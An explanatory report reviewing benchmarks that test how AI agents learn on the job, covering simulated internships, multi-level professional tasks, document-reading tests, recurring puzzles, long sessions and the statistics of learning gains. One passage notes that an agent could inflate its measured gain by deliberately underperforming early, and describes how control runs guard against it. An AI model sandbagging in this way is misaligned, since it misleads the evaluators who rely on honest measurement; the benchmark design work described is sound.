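Trainee-Bench and the Continual Learning Exam treat an AI agent as a new employee. The agent receives a series of office tasks, has to find out how the workplace operates, and can use what it learns on later tasks. A third test, CL-bench, covers a smaller part of starting a job, which is reading the manual.

### How people start a job

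Employers often test an applicant's present skill, for example by asking a typist to type. The psychologists Ivan Robertson and Sylvia Downs studied trainability tests, which measure learning instead. An instructor teaches the applicant a small part of the job, then scores how well the applicant does it without help. In the insurance office, an instructor might explain the rules for water damage and then give Ruth and Daniel ten such claims each. Ruth could still do better because she already knew the rules, so a careful instructor would choose a part of the job that was new to both.

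While working on *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR found by accident how much familiarity with a workplace can speed up work. It gave a handful of real jobs from one of its own software projects to outside contractors who had never seen the code. On the four jobs with times for both groups, the project's maintainers took 35 minutes in total and the contractors took 356. The contractors were 5 to 18 times slower, depending on the job, and one of their four solutions needed changes before the maintainers could use it.

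METR also gave the jobs to three AI models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The models' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers' times. One job, adding simple comments to ten files, took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 93 minutes. The models failed at it in about 30 attempts. The contractors often didn't know the project's tools, while the models knew the tools but struggled with the wider context of the code.

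Four jobs are too few for a reliable estimate, and the maintainers may also have been better at this kind of work. The comparison covers only the start and end of a learning curve. A contractor who did ten more jobs on the same project would presumably get faster, but METR did not measure how quickly. It notes that junior engineers often need weeks of onboarding before they contribute much.

### An intern's first two days

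Trainee-Bench, released in January 2026, simulates a company in which the agent is an intern. Fu, Mei and colleagues (*The Agent's First Day*, 2026) wrote 181 task templates for it, such as checking transactions, planning an advertising campaign or monitoring a website. A program fills in each template with random names, files and figures, so an agent can't succeed by memorising answers. The main test has 50 scenarios with two to six tasks each.

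Tasks arrive over time and have different deadlines. The agent may have to stop work to attend a meeting, and may learn about its next assignment only there. The instructions also leave out information the agent needs, such as a password or the location of a handbook, so it has to search the company's files or ask simulated colleagues. For example, Sarah Thomas, a marketing manager, says where the advertising handbook is only if Alice asks her how to plan the campaign.

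Each task has several checkpoints, such as asking the right person for authorisation. The success rate counts only fully completed tasks, while the checkpoint score gives partial credit. An agent that passes three of four checkpoints on one task and one of two on another has a checkpoint score of 0.625 and a success rate of zero.

Fu and colleagues describe Gemini 3 Flash, which completed 35% of tasks, as the best model, but their results table now includes a newer model, GLM-5, which completed 45%. Gemini's figure may be slightly too low, because its success rates for scenarios of different sizes range from 36% to 50%, so their average cannot be 35%. GPT-5.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet each completed 23%.

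Most failures were on hard tasks, which hide more of the necessary information. GPT-5.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet completed 37% of easy tasks and 8% of hard ones. Gemini completed 32% of the hard tasks and used its tools far more than either model, about 232 times per scenario compared with 62 for GPT-5.1. GLM-5 did better with 79 tool calls, although the researchers concluded that reliable work requires as much activity as Gemini's.

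These scores measure how well an agent performs on its first day in an unfamiliar office, which depends mostly on skill it already has. To measure learning, Fu and colleagues built another 50 scenarios that each last two days. The second day has the same kinds of task as the first, in the same order, but with different details. After the first day, the agent gets feedback on every checkpoint it missed, for instance that it should have asked the personnel department who maintains the website. It then uses a memory system called MUSE to write lessons for the next day.

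The table shows the checkpoint scores of the two models they tested:

| Model | Tasks | Day 1 | Day 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | All | 0.42 | 0.36 | −0.06 |
| GPT-4o | Easy | 0.61 | 0.50 | −0.11 |
| GPT-4o | Hard | 0.20 | 0.24 | +0.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | All | 0.36 | 0.33 | −0.03 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Easy | 0.40 | 0.28 | −0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Hard | 0.21 | 0.24 | +0.03 |

Both models did worse overall with a day's experience. The researchers say this is because each lesson concerned one missed checkpoint, while the agent often failed at a different one on the second day. On easy tasks, the agent had made few mistakes, so it had few lessons, and these could mislead it. This fits the finding from Continual Learning Bench that many stored lessons do harm.

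But the experiment lacks a run of the second day without the lessons, the baseline that Continual Learning Bench would use to calculate gain. Scores could fall even if the lessons helped, because the random details might have made the second day harder. DeepSeek-R1's overall score on the second day is also higher than its scores on both easy and hard tasks, which is impossible unless some tasks belonged to neither group. Both models were old by 2026, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

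### What a mentor's hints can show

Fu and colleagues also had a person give GPT-4o hints on some of the hard tasks. Its average score rose from 0.24 to 0.83, while repeated rounds of learning from its own experience added only 0.04.

In the advertising task, the agent had to read a map of where potential customers lived and choose the channels that would reach the most people within a budget. It scored 0.31 without help, 0.62 when the mentor supplied the correct population figures, and 0.85 when the mentor instead told it to treat the choice as a knapsack problem, a standard problem of getting the most value within a fixed limit. With both hints, it got a perfect score.

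In a second task, planning a staff event, the agent's score rose from 0.17 to 0.72 when hints gave it the valid dates and the necessary files. Two further hints about strategy made no difference, because the agent kept making calculation errors.

The rise to 0.83 shows that the agent could use good advice, but some of that advice already contained part of the work. The agent also had the hints while it worked, whereas in a trainability test the teaching stops before the scoring starts. An equivalent test would give the agent a different campaign the next day, without the mentor, and check whether it recognised another knapsack problem.

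### Five assignments in the same role

The Continual Learning Exam, released in October 2026, has 120 tasks covering 89 professional roles, from finance to chip design. Each task has five assignments, called levels, and the agent must pass each level to reach the next. *Continual Learning Exam* reports that more than 50 professionals wrote the tasks around their own work, using real files with duplicates and contradictions left in. The agent also works with 19 simulated applications, including email and Slack.

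In one ladder, the agent joins a team that uses an old version of a processor design called Ibex:

1. It compares the old version with the latest one and lists the fixes that affect the team's chips.
2. It uses that list to find out why a counter on the chip gives wrong readings.
3. It adapts the fixes to the old design and tests them.
4. It checks the patched design for security problems.
5. It writes a notice for customers about faults in two chips the company has already sold, one of which uses an even older design.

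The files and application records carry over from level to level within a ladder and reset when a new ladder begins. The agent's weights stay fixed, but it can keep its notes and other memory through all 120 ladders.

The testers ran each system twice. In the first run, the agent could submit its work once per level. In the second, an agent that failed learned which broad category of requirements it had missed and could try once more. The best system was Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code:

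| | One submission | Feedback and a second submission |
|---|---|---|
| Levels passed | 42.2% | 47.7% |
| Ladders completed | 20.0% | 23.3% |

The 47.7% score understates how well Opus 5 did on the levels it attempted. An agent that fails a level can't try the rest of the ladder, and the remaining levels count as failures. In the second run, Opus 5 reached 378 of the 600 levels and passed 286, or 76% of those it reached.

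The grading is also strict, because the work must satisfy every item on a level's checklist, which has 27 items on average. The grader is an AI agent that agreed with human graders on 96.9% of individual items. If its disagreements were independent and as common on correct work as on other work, a flawless submission with 27 items would have only a 42% chance of having every item marked correctly. Real grading errors probably cluster in a few difficult submissions, so the actual chance should be higher, but we can't work out from the published agreement rate how often the grader gets a whole level right.

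### Does the exam measure learning?

The exam has no run in which the agent works without its earlier experience. *Continual Learning Exam* acknowledges that measuring what retained knowledge contributes would require a separate run with the agent's memory reset before each ladder. Without that run, a high score could come from a system that learns well or from one that was already good at professional work.

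The difference between the two published runs can't replace that comparison, because the second run adds both feedback and another attempt. An agent may pass on its second attempt simply because it got another chance. Sonnet 5 gained 13.2 percentage points from the two together and Opus 5 gained 5.5, which suggests that Sonnet made better use of them or had more mistakes that were easy to fix. Chance also affects the results. DeepSeek V4 Pro, running in the OpenClaw harness, passed fewer levels with feedback and another attempt than without them.

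The pass rates along the ladder look more like a learning curve. In the second run, the typical system passed 55% of the second levels it reached and 80% of the fifth levels. But the same pattern can appear without any learning. Suppose half the ladders are easy, with a 90% chance of passing each level, and half are hard, with a 30% chance:

| Level | Share of ladders still going that are easy | Pass rate |
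|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 90% | 84% |

The agent's ability never changes in this example, but its pass rate rises because it fails the hard ladders early and is left with the easy ones. The exam's developers give the same warning about their own figures.

The levels also get harder, which could hide learning. The average checklist grows from 19 items at the first level to 37 at the fifth. An agent with an independent 98% chance of satisfying each item would pass 68% of 19-item checklists and 47% of 37-item ones, so it would have to improve just to keep its pass rate steady.

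The comparison of harnesses has the same problem. Six models took the exam in both OpenClaw and another harness, Hermes-Agent. With feedback, they passed an average of 28.2% of levels in Hermes-Agent and 16.8% in OpenClaw. Hermes-Agent may be better at keeping useful lessons, or it may just be better at handling files and tools.

The exam already has most of what a proper test of learning would need, because testers can start an agent partway up a ladder with the necessary files prepared. They could give level 3 to one agent that had worked through the first two levels and to another that had only the finished files. The difference in performance would show how much the first agent had learned beyond what was in the files. EdgeBench's comparison of long runs and fresh starts could not separate that learning from the benefit of having the files.

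### Reading the manual

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which is separate from Continual Learning Bench, tests how well a model can apply documents it has never seen. It has 1,899 tasks based on 500 sets of documents. Some documents set out the laws of an invented country or the rules of a new programming language. Others are real but obscure product manuals, or experimental data in which the model has to discover a pattern.

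When tested without the documents, a model solved less than 1% of the CL-bench tasks, so almost all of a CL-bench score comes from what the model has just read. This makes the score much better evidence of learning than a score on the Continual Learning Exam, although it covers only a single reading and not improvement with practice.

The best of ten models, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of tasks, and the average was 17.2%. Models did worst on tasks that required them to work out a pattern from data or reason about a simulated system, solving 11.8% of these on average. By late May 2026, GPT-5.4 had taken the lead with 27.9%, according to The Aggregate Digest (2026). The models that now lead most other tests had not yet been released.

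An answer must meet every requirement to get credit, as in the Continual Learning Exam, and there are about 17 requirements per task. One task used the manual for a fictional fleet of delivery drones. A user asked for an urgent delivery of hazardous material and told the model to use a nonexistent command to skip the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the command, but its alternative left out the mandatory request for airspace clearance. The answer got no credit because it met only two of the four requirements.

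Most failures are near misses of this kind. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 met 76% of the individual requirements but solved only 22.6% of the tasks. In 281 tasks it missed exactly one requirement, and about three quarters of those misses concerned a local rule about how to do the work, not a fact. For example, a manual might require a particular warning label for any gap in a series of event numbers, and a model that finds the gap but leaves out the label fails the task.

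A new employee makes the same sort of mistake, because nobody mentions the rule when assigning the work. Zhong and colleagues found that 77% of these local rules could not be inferred from the user's request, but 95.5% could be traced to the documents. They then had GPT-5.1 list the rules before answering, check its draft against the list and correct it, which raised its score to 28.1%. When they gave the model a list from a different task, it did worse than with no list, so the benefit came from the rules themselves and not just the extra checking.

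### How close these tests come to a real job

Of the three tests, the Continual Learning Exam has the most realistic work but the weakest evidence about learning, while CL-bench has the least realistic work but the strongest evidence. Only Trainee-Bench repeats the same kinds of work on a second day, and it would be the closest to a trainability test if it had a control run.

Trainee-Bench also does the most to simulate colleagues, though they are very limited. Sarah Thomas, for example, is instructed to give a specific answer to a specific question and volunteer nothing else. A real manager might notice that an intern had misunderstood the task, or might give outdated advice. Trainee-Bench tests the useful skill of knowing whom to ask, but newcomers also need to judge whether the answer is any good.

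Much of what people learn at work is tacit knowledge, which experienced staff use without having put it into words. An automatically graded test can hardly include it, because someone has to write down what counts as a correct answer. The exam comes closest by having agents pick up a user's preferences from earlier assignments. Epoch AI's *CL-bench Life* describes a companion to CL-bench with 405 tasks based on everyday messages, scattered notes and records of people's activities. These materials resemble what a newcomer has to make sense of more closely than a well-organised manual does, but the text the model receives still contains everything it needs.

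The biggest difference between these tests and a real job is how long they last. Opus 5 spent an average of about half an hour on each ladder in the exam, partly because many ladders ended early. Trainee-Bench lasts two simulated days. METR's junior engineers may need weeks before they are much use. A person who stays in a job for months also has to remember rules that rarely come up and notice when they change. In the exam, an agent that finishes a ladder or runs out of attempts at a level moves on to the next ladder and never returns, so its score doesn't measure how much of the earlier work it has forgotten.

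## What agents keep between tasks (Continual-ARC and AgentCL)

Continual-ARC tests agents on puzzles that return after a gap with new inputs, so an agent that saved something useful from an earlier attempt can solve them more efficiently. AgentCL also tests memory across tasks, but it controls how much later tasks can reuse from earlier ones. Results on both depend heavily on what the agent writes down and whether it rereads its notes.

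The main version of *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) uses 25 of the original ARC grid puzzles. Each puzzle comes up eight times, for a total of 200 visits. About four puzzles are in rotation at once, and a puzzle may drop out for a while before it returns. Half of the gaps last five visits or fewer, but the longest is 141. A program generates a new input for every visit, so a saved answer is useless, but the puzzle's rule stays the same. A label identifies the puzzle, so the agent doesn't have to recognise it.

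The agent starts each visit in a new conversation and sees only the label and the input grid. It can request up to eight demonstrations, which are solved examples of the same puzzle. Each demonstration or wrong answer uses one point of a 16-point budget, and the visit ends after eight wrong answers. A failed visit counts as using all 16 points, however few demonstrations the agent requested.

### One puzzle over eight visits

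In one ARC puzzle, the answer shows the input grid and its three rotations in four quadrants. Suppose an agent buys three demonstrations on its first visit, puts two of the rotations in the wrong places, and then gets the answer right. The visit costs 4 points. When the puzzle returns with a different grid, the cost depends on what the agent kept:

| What the agent kept | First visit | Each return | All eight visits | Share learned |
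|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 32 | 0 |
| The demonstrations, but it still makes one mistake | 4 | 1 | 11 | 0.75 |
| A working program for the rule | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

The last column uses this formula:

share learned = (cost with nothing kept − actual cost) ÷ (cost with nothing kept − cost with perfect memory)

To find the point total when nothing is kept, Lenton and colleagues run the same agent again and erase its memory before each visit, as in the stateless run of Continual Learning Bench. An agent with perfect memory adds points only on the first visit. The learnable budget is the difference between these two totals, which is 28 points in this example. An agent that keeps only the demonstrations avoids 21 of those points.

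Unlike normalized gain in Continual Learning Bench, this formula excludes the first visit when calculating how much an agent can learn, so an agent with perfect memory scores exactly 1.

### What the agents saved

Lenton and colleagues ran GPT-6 Luna in three harnesses, Prime Agent, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw, at three levels of reasoning effort. The instructions always said that puzzles would recur with new inputs and that demonstrations cost points. The table gives the range across the nine combinations:

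| Further instructions about saving | Share learned |
|---|---|
| None | −0.15 to 0.04 |
| Save anything that could help later | −0.22 to 0.50 |
| Write, test, save and reuse a program for each puzzle | 0.17 to 0.62 |

Chance could explain why any of the nine results in the first row differ from zero. A simple program that stored the demonstrations and showed them to the model again, with no harness, scored 0.19 to 0.28. The comparison runs for the last row used the same detailed instructions but erased the memory, so the gains came from what the agents kept, not from the instructions.

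Prime Agent discards notes at the end of a session unless the agent marks them as global. The prompt included this rule, but GPT-6 Luna saved no global notes in 600 sessions. Hermes-Agent saved files and loaded them on almost every return. Most of the files held general advice on how to approach a puzzle, which did not lower the cost.

OpenClaw's problem was mostly retrieval. It copies a memory into the file it loads in later sessions only after the agent has searched for that memory several times, and the agent rarely searched. When told to save generously, the agent wrote dozens of notes, many named for particular puzzles. But in the surviving logs, it returned to a puzzle 329 times and read a note named for that puzzle only once. With the detailed instructions, which specified where to look, it opened the puzzle's saved program on at least three quarters of returns.

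The testers' set-up was partly to blame. They left OpenClaw's memory search without the service it needed, and a configuration error stopped some of Prime Agent's tools from loading, including one for reviewing its notes. Lenton and colleagues fixed these faults and repeated parts of the experiment but found no clear improvement, although they used different models for the Prime Agent check. Lenton's employer also builds agent systems, but it made none of the three harnesses.

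GLM-5.3 Flash was better at saving notes. Running in Prime Agent without special instructions, it saved a rule in words for all 25 puzzles. But Prime Agent showed it only six notes at the start of each visit and chose them before the puzzle was known. GLM already had a note about the puzzle on 154 return visits, but Prime Agent showed that note on only 40 of them. GLM used 10.6% of the budget on those 40 visits and 23.7% on the other 114, so useful notes often went unused because Prime Agent didn't show them.

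### Ability and habit

GPT-6 Luna could write a program for a puzzle, save it and reuse it, but did so only when told to. Its low scores without instructions were therefore largely due to not using an ability it had. Kimi K3.1 Pro also did much better with instructions, on a version with harder puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Its share learned rose from 0.04, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, to 0.66 with special instructions.

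Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, was also limited by its ability. The detailed instructions did not measurably help it. It did better when GLM wrote the notes and both models had the instructions, but its share learned was still only 0.29. In 50 late visits under these conditions, Qwen opened the saved program for the puzzle 30 times. The program would have given the right answer in 27 of those visits, but Qwen solved only 17 of the 27. In two cases it made a mistake when retyping the grid.

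Epoch AI leaves note-taking to the agent in EBR-bench, so a low score could come from poor ability or poor habits. Lenton and colleagues ran their test with and without a paragraph of instructions in the prompt, which shows how much those instructions can change the score.

The detailed instructions also gave the agents a strategy that suits the test. Every ARC puzzle has an exact rule that fits in a short program, and the label identifies which program to run. At the insurance office, nobody could tell Daniel on his first day which details of 400 claims would matter later, and much of what he needed to remember wouldn't fit in a program. The guided scores therefore show that the agents can keep useful records when someone else has worked out what is useful.

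### Old puzzles and new ones

After the 200 visits, Lenton and colleagues stop the agent from learning and test it twice, first on fresh inputs for the 25 familiar puzzles and then on 100 puzzles it hasn't seen. The score is the percentage by which the experienced agent spends less than the memory-free agent.

Notes and programs helped with familiar puzzles but helped little with new ones. With the detailed instructions, GLM saved 74% on familiar puzzles and 7% on new ones, though the 7% could be due to chance. Even a ready-made library of 131 functions used to build the puzzles' rules did not help, because GLM rarely used them.

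Training the weights did help with new puzzles. The researchers trained Qwen to imitate the moves that GLM would have made in the situations Qwen met. They also tried putting every file GLM had saved into the prompt of an untrained Qwen:

| How Qwen received GLM's help | Saved on familiar puzzles | Saved on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| All of GLM's saved files in the prompt | 64% | 2% |
| Training on GLM's moves | 57% | 29% |

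The two methods did about equally well on familiar puzzles, so better memory alone doesn't explain the difference on new ones. This fits Xu and colleagues' argument that a written lesson helps only when the new situation looks enough like the old one.

Some of Qwen's improvement came from learning to operate the harness. Before training, it solved 31 of the 100 new puzzles without any harness but only 18 in Prime Agent, often because it failed to write its action in a readable form. After training, it solved 47 to 52 in Prime Agent, well above the 31 it had solved without a harness, so it must also have learned something about the puzzles. But the training used about 21,000 examples from a stronger model, and the test's budget didn't count them. Training Qwen only on the outcomes of its own games did not work reliably. The result is therefore better evidence about learning from a stronger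 model than about learning from experience alone.

Because puzzles return, researchers can also test for forgetting. Lenton and colleagues compared the puzzles left unseen the longest with those seen most recently, and found no measurable loss with any method. But their training method replays all earlier games, and the stream is short compared with months in a job.

### Controlling what later tasks can reuse

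*AgentCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of task stream, with tasks in coding, research and language reasoning. The controlled stream is designed so that later tasks can reuse solutions, evidence or ways of working from earlier ones. The naive stream puts tasks in a row with no guarantee that anything carries over.

Shu and colleagues found little difference between memory designs on naive task streams, but clearer differences in how well agents learned on controlled streams. Memory designs are harder to tell apart when few tasks can benefit from earlier work. Suppose a good memory lets an agent reuse 80% of the relevant earlier work and a poor one 20%, and each reuse turns a failure into a success. If 50 tasks out of 100 can benefit, the good memory adds 40 successes and the poor one 10. If only four can benefit, the two memories add about three and one,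 a difference that chance could easily hide. Asawa made a similar point about chaining unrelated competition problems.

A controlled stream probably exaggerates how much memory would help in ordinary work, because its designers made sure there was something to reuse. Naive streams are still useful for finding cases where memory does harm. Shu and colleagues found that the gains from memory were often small on naive streams and on held-out tasks, which the agent had not seen before, and that memory sometimes made performance worse.

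AgentCL reports gains in plasticity, stability and generalization. *SWE-Bench-CL* (2025), an earlier test for coding agents, defines plasticity as the average success rate on each task immediately after the agent has worked on it, and stability as how well the agent maintains its performance on earlier tasks. Continual Learning Bench defines both terms differently. Generalization means doing better on tasks the agent has not seen, which AgentCL tests with its held-out tasks.

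AgentCL also runs agents through the stream a second time, according to Lenton and colleagues' comparison of benchmarks. A second pass can show whether agents retained what they learned, but the tasks are identical, so an agent could succeed by looking up its old answer. Continual-ARC avoids this by changing the input every time.

### Written skills and new tools

Many harnesses let agents save skills, which are files of instructions for a particular kind of work. *SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways for agents to write their own skills on 20 realistic tasks. It graded the skill itself, the steps the agent took when using it, and the final result. This makes it easier to tell whether an agent failed because its instructions were poor or because it didn't follow good ones.

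Agents did better with every method than with no skills, but no method was best across all tasks and models. Skills helped most when a task had a clear, repeatable procedure, and much less when the work was open-ended. Stronger models did not consistently write better skills, so we can't assume that better models will solve this part of the problem.

The tools around an agent can change too. *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) keeps its 802 tasks fixed and adds tools, skills or specialist agents in three to six stages. The agent always gets everything added so far, not just what the current task needs, so it has to ignore a growing number of distractions. Because the tasks stay the same, testers can see whether an agent starts to fail at tasks it could do when it had fewer tools.

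### Sessions that are never reset

Many people now use coding agents and personal assistants in one long session, where the history and files of each task remain available for the next. In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) compared agents that started each task afresh with agents that worked through up to 40 tasks in a single session. They took the tasks from two existing benchmarks and did not choose them to reward memory.

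The average success rates of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's fell by 5.9 percentage points. But the agents became less consistent. The share of tasks that a model solved on every attempt fell in eight of the nine combinations of model and task set. On the coding tasks, GPT-5.4's average fell by only 0.2 points, but the share it solved in all three attempts fell by 7.6 points.

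An average can hide this. Suppose an agent tries two tasks three times each. In fresh sessions, it solves one task every time and the other once. In long sessions, it solves each task twice. It succeeds in four of six attempts either way, but in long sessions the user can't rely on it for either task.

One agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130. The script stayed in the agent's folder, and the agent reused it on later tasks without checking whether there were more contacts. Across the three models, runs whose scripts had a fixed limit succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs whose scripts checked that they had fetched everything. The researchers did not assign the scripts at random, so some of the difference may come from the tasks. Saved programs were the best thing to keep in Continual-ARC, but this example shows how they can do harm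 when the agent hasn't tested them properly.

Froger and colleagues raised the context window from 200,000 to 1 million tokens on the coding tasks, which gave the models room for more history, but all three did worse in long sessions.

Training reduced the drop in performance in long sessions. Froger and colleagues trained one copy of Meta's Muse Glimmer-30B on sequences of assistant tasks within long sessions, and rewarded it for success on later tasks as well as the current one. They trained another copy on single tasks from the same data. On coding tasks, which neither copy had seen in this training, the first copy did 6.0 points worse in long sessions than in fresh ones, and the second did 21.9 points worse. The first copy also ran tests in an average of 2.7 turns per task, compared with about 1.1 for the second.

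## What makes a learning score reliable

A learning score can rise because later tasks were easier, the agent had more chances to get lucky, or the testers changed the software around it. The tests described so far address only some of these problems.

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports how much its scores vary from run to run. It tests agents on 20 text games with hidden rules that can contradict common sense. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, and working hard doesn't. An agent plays each game five times, or ten if the game is hard, and the researchers repeat the whole series three times. A score of 100 is the best result they know to be possible, or their best estimate of it. The learning gain is the average score on the last two or three plays minus the average on the first two or three.

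### The tests side by side

| Test | What is new to the system | Unit of experience | Control run | Human comparison | Memory allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Rules and goal of each game | Game actions | None | Median first-time player who finished the level | Notes, or the developer's own history features |
| Continual Learning Bench | Hidden structure shared by a series of problems | Problems (12 to 120) | Memory erased before each problem | None yet | Any |
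| EBR-bench | Strategy for an obscure board game | Playthroughs (10) | Separate run of two playthroughs | 13 acquaintances of the developers | Notes and compaction |
| EdgeBench | Mostly newly built tasks | Hours (12 or more) | Fresh starts, for one model on 17 tasks | Expert hours per task, no learning curve | Files, history and compaction |
| Trainee-Bench | Details of a simulated office | Days (2) | None | None reported | Written lessons |
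| Continual Learning Exam | Files and preferences in a job | Assignments (5 per ladder) | None | None reported | Files, notes and other memory |
| CL-bench | Supplied documents | One reading | Same tasks without the documents | None reported | Context window |
| Continual-ARC | Rule of each puzzle | Visits, demonstrations and wrong answers | Memory erased before each visit | None | Any, including changes to the weights |
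| AgentCL | Material that later tasks can reuse | Tasks | Memory erased | None reported | Various memory systems |
| Learn2Play Bench | Hidden rules of each game | Episodes (5 or 10) | Agents that forget every episode | 21 to 30 students per game | History, notes or written lessons |

None of these tests uses money as its main unit, though some developers publish costs. The choice of unit can change the result. In Learn2Play, Claude Opus 5 gained 21.3 points in one harness at an estimated $2.57 per episode, and GPT-5.6 Sol gained 22.2 in another at $0.14. They learned about equally well per episode, but Opus 5 cost about 18 times as much.

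*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* warns against comparing scores from different papers, because their tests rarely give agents the same context window length, retrieval limit or computing power.

Comparisons with humans depend heavily on which people's scores are used. Li and colleagues report that a composite "top human", made up of the best player in each game, reached an average peak of 84.3, above every AI system they tested. The average peak for all participants was 43.6, below ten of the 11 models in the main comparison.

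### Why a rising score is not enough

Suppose two agents each work through five tasks with a maximum score of 100. The testers then repeat the same tasks in the same order, erasing each agent's memory before every task:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, with its experience | 60 | 62 | 64 | 66 | 68 | 64 |
| A, memory erased | 59 | 58 | 57 | 58 | 58 | 58 |
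| B, with its experience | 20 | 35 | 45 | 50 | 52 | 40.4 |
| B, memory erased | 20 | 34 | 45 | 49 | 52 | 40 |

System A learns more from experience than system B, although A's score rises by only 8 points and B's by 32. B's tasks happened to run from hard to easy, and its score rises almost as much without memory of earlier tasks. Experience accounts for 6 points of A's gain and only 0.4 of B's.

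In the Learn2Play results, Kimi K3's score rose by 16.9 points over a series and Opus 5's by 11.4 when agents could read the full record of earlier episodes. Without memory, Kimi's score rose by 0.3 and Opus 5's fell by 5.1. Subtracting these changes gives gains of 16.6 for Kimi and 16.5 for Opus 5, which removes nearly all of Kimi's apparent lead. The published learning gain doesn't include this subtraction.

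Testers can also vary the order of tasks. Asawa and colleagues shuffled the problems within each stage for most of their repeated runs. Shuffling evens out accidental differences in difficulty but not planned differences between stages, so it doesn't replace a control run.

The control run has to allow as many attempts as the run it is compared with. If an agent learns nothing and its scores vary around 50 with a standard deviation of 10, its best score will average about 56 after two attempts and 65 after ten, so a chart of its best score so far will look like a learning curve. In Learn2Play, Opus 5 without memory averaged 36.6 per episode, but its best episode in a series averaged 53.4. To avoid this problem, EBR-bench uses the best of two attempts on both sides of its comparison, and EdgeBench's restart experiment gives both methods the same total time.

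An agent can also inflate its gain by deliberately doing poorly in early attempts, so Epoch AI uses a separate short run as its control. Continual-ARC counts every visit from the start, so an agent gains nothing by holding back. The same problem affects people. Li and colleagues paid participants extra for the highest scores, so a participant could use the early episodes to experiment without giving up the bonus.

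Prior knowledge is harder to remove, because erasing an agent's memory doesn't erase what the model learned in training. Subtracting the control score removes what that knowledge adds to both runs. But a model that knows how companies usually organise their databases may also learn the layout of a new one faster, and the gain still includes this advantage. EdgeBench reduces the problem by measuring learning speed on tasks where models started with similar scores. Learn2Play uses invented rules instead, although a rule that contradicts common sense also tests how readily a model gives up an expectation.

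Even a good score on an invented game doesn't prove that the agent found the rule. In three of its five episodes of a game about serving food to a king, GPT-5 Mini chose the first dish on the menu at all three banquets, although the king accepted that dish only some of the time. Any success with this method was luck. Li and colleagues therefore also searched the records for evidence that agents had worked out the rules.

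### Unequal headroom

Continual Learning Bench divides a gain by the headroom, meaning the points still available. Richard Hake's 1998 survey of six thousand physics students' mechanics test results used the same calculation. In the example above, A gains 6 of the 42 points available to it, or 14%, and B gains 0.4 of 60, or 0.7%.

Ratios can mislead too. Lenton and colleagues compare an agent that cuts its spending from 2% of the budget to 1% with one that cuts it from 100% to 90%. The first agent halves its spending and the second reduces it by only a tenth, but the second saves ten times as much of the budget. They publish both the relative and absolute savings and don't combine them into a single score.

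An error in the maximum also makes the headroom wrong. Li and colleagues determined the best possible score exactly for 14 of their 20 games, and used estimates or partial results for the other six. If the true maximum in the example were 80, A's normalized gain would be 27% instead of 14%. Testers can limit these problems by leaving out tasks that a system nearly solves without experience, and by publishing the starting score and raw gain alongside the normalized gain.

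### Why gains are noisier than scores

Each of the two scores behind a gain has its own random error. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, follows this formula:

Var(gain) = Var(stateful) + Var(stateless) − 2 × Cov(stateful, stateless)

The last term is the covariance, which measures how much the two scores rise and fall together. If the scores vary independently, the covariance is zero and the two variances add up.

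Suppose each of the four averages in the example has a standard error of 3 points. The standard error of A's gain is then √(9 + 9), or 4.2. An error of 3 is small relative to a score of 64, but an error of 4.2 is large relative to a gain of 6. The 95% confidence interval for A's gain runs from about −2 to 14. Comparing A's gain with B's uses all four averages, so the standard error rises to 6, and the difference of 5.6 between the agents could easily be due to chance.

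Using the same tasks in both runs makes the measured gain more reliable, because a hard set of tasks lowers both scores. If this gave A's two averages a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of its gain would fall from 4.2 to 1.9. But using the same tasks can't remove luck within a run, such as which idea the agent happens to try first.

The same pattern appears in Learn2Play's comparison of 11 models in one harness:

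| | Lowest model | Highest model | Typical standard deviation of one series | Range ÷ standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 22.3 | 61.0 | 3.1 | 12 |
| Learning gain | 9.2 | 25.2 | 3.9 | 4 |

The noise is only slightly larger for learning gains, but the differences between models are much smaller. Qwen 3.8 Max had the largest gain, 25.2, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 23.8 and Claude Opus 5.5 with 23.0. With three series per model, Qwen's lead of 2.2 over Opus 5.5 has a standard error of about 3.4, so we can't tell which of the two learned more.

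Asawa and colleagues ran the stateless control only once, which makes the problem worse. If a stateless run varies as much as each of their five stateful runs, the true margin of error is √6 (about 2.4) times the published one. Their top result, a normalized gain of 25.4% ± 3.6, would become 25.4% ± 8.8. Stateless runs may vary less, since an early mistake can't affect later problems, but one run isn't enough to check this.

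### The software around the model

Li and colleagues also tested two models in more than one harness. In OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, GPT-5.6 Sol had a learning gain of 14.5 points, the ninth highest of 11 models. In OpenAI's Codex, its gain was 22.2 points, which would have put it fourth. Opus 5 had a gain of 21.3 points in OpenCode and 27.1 in Anthropic's Claude Code.

*SCLATE* (2026) compared ten models across three harnesses and several memory systems and found that models differ widely in how they use the same harness and memory. A learning score therefore describes a particular combination of model, harness and memory. To measure what one part contributes, testers have to change only that part.

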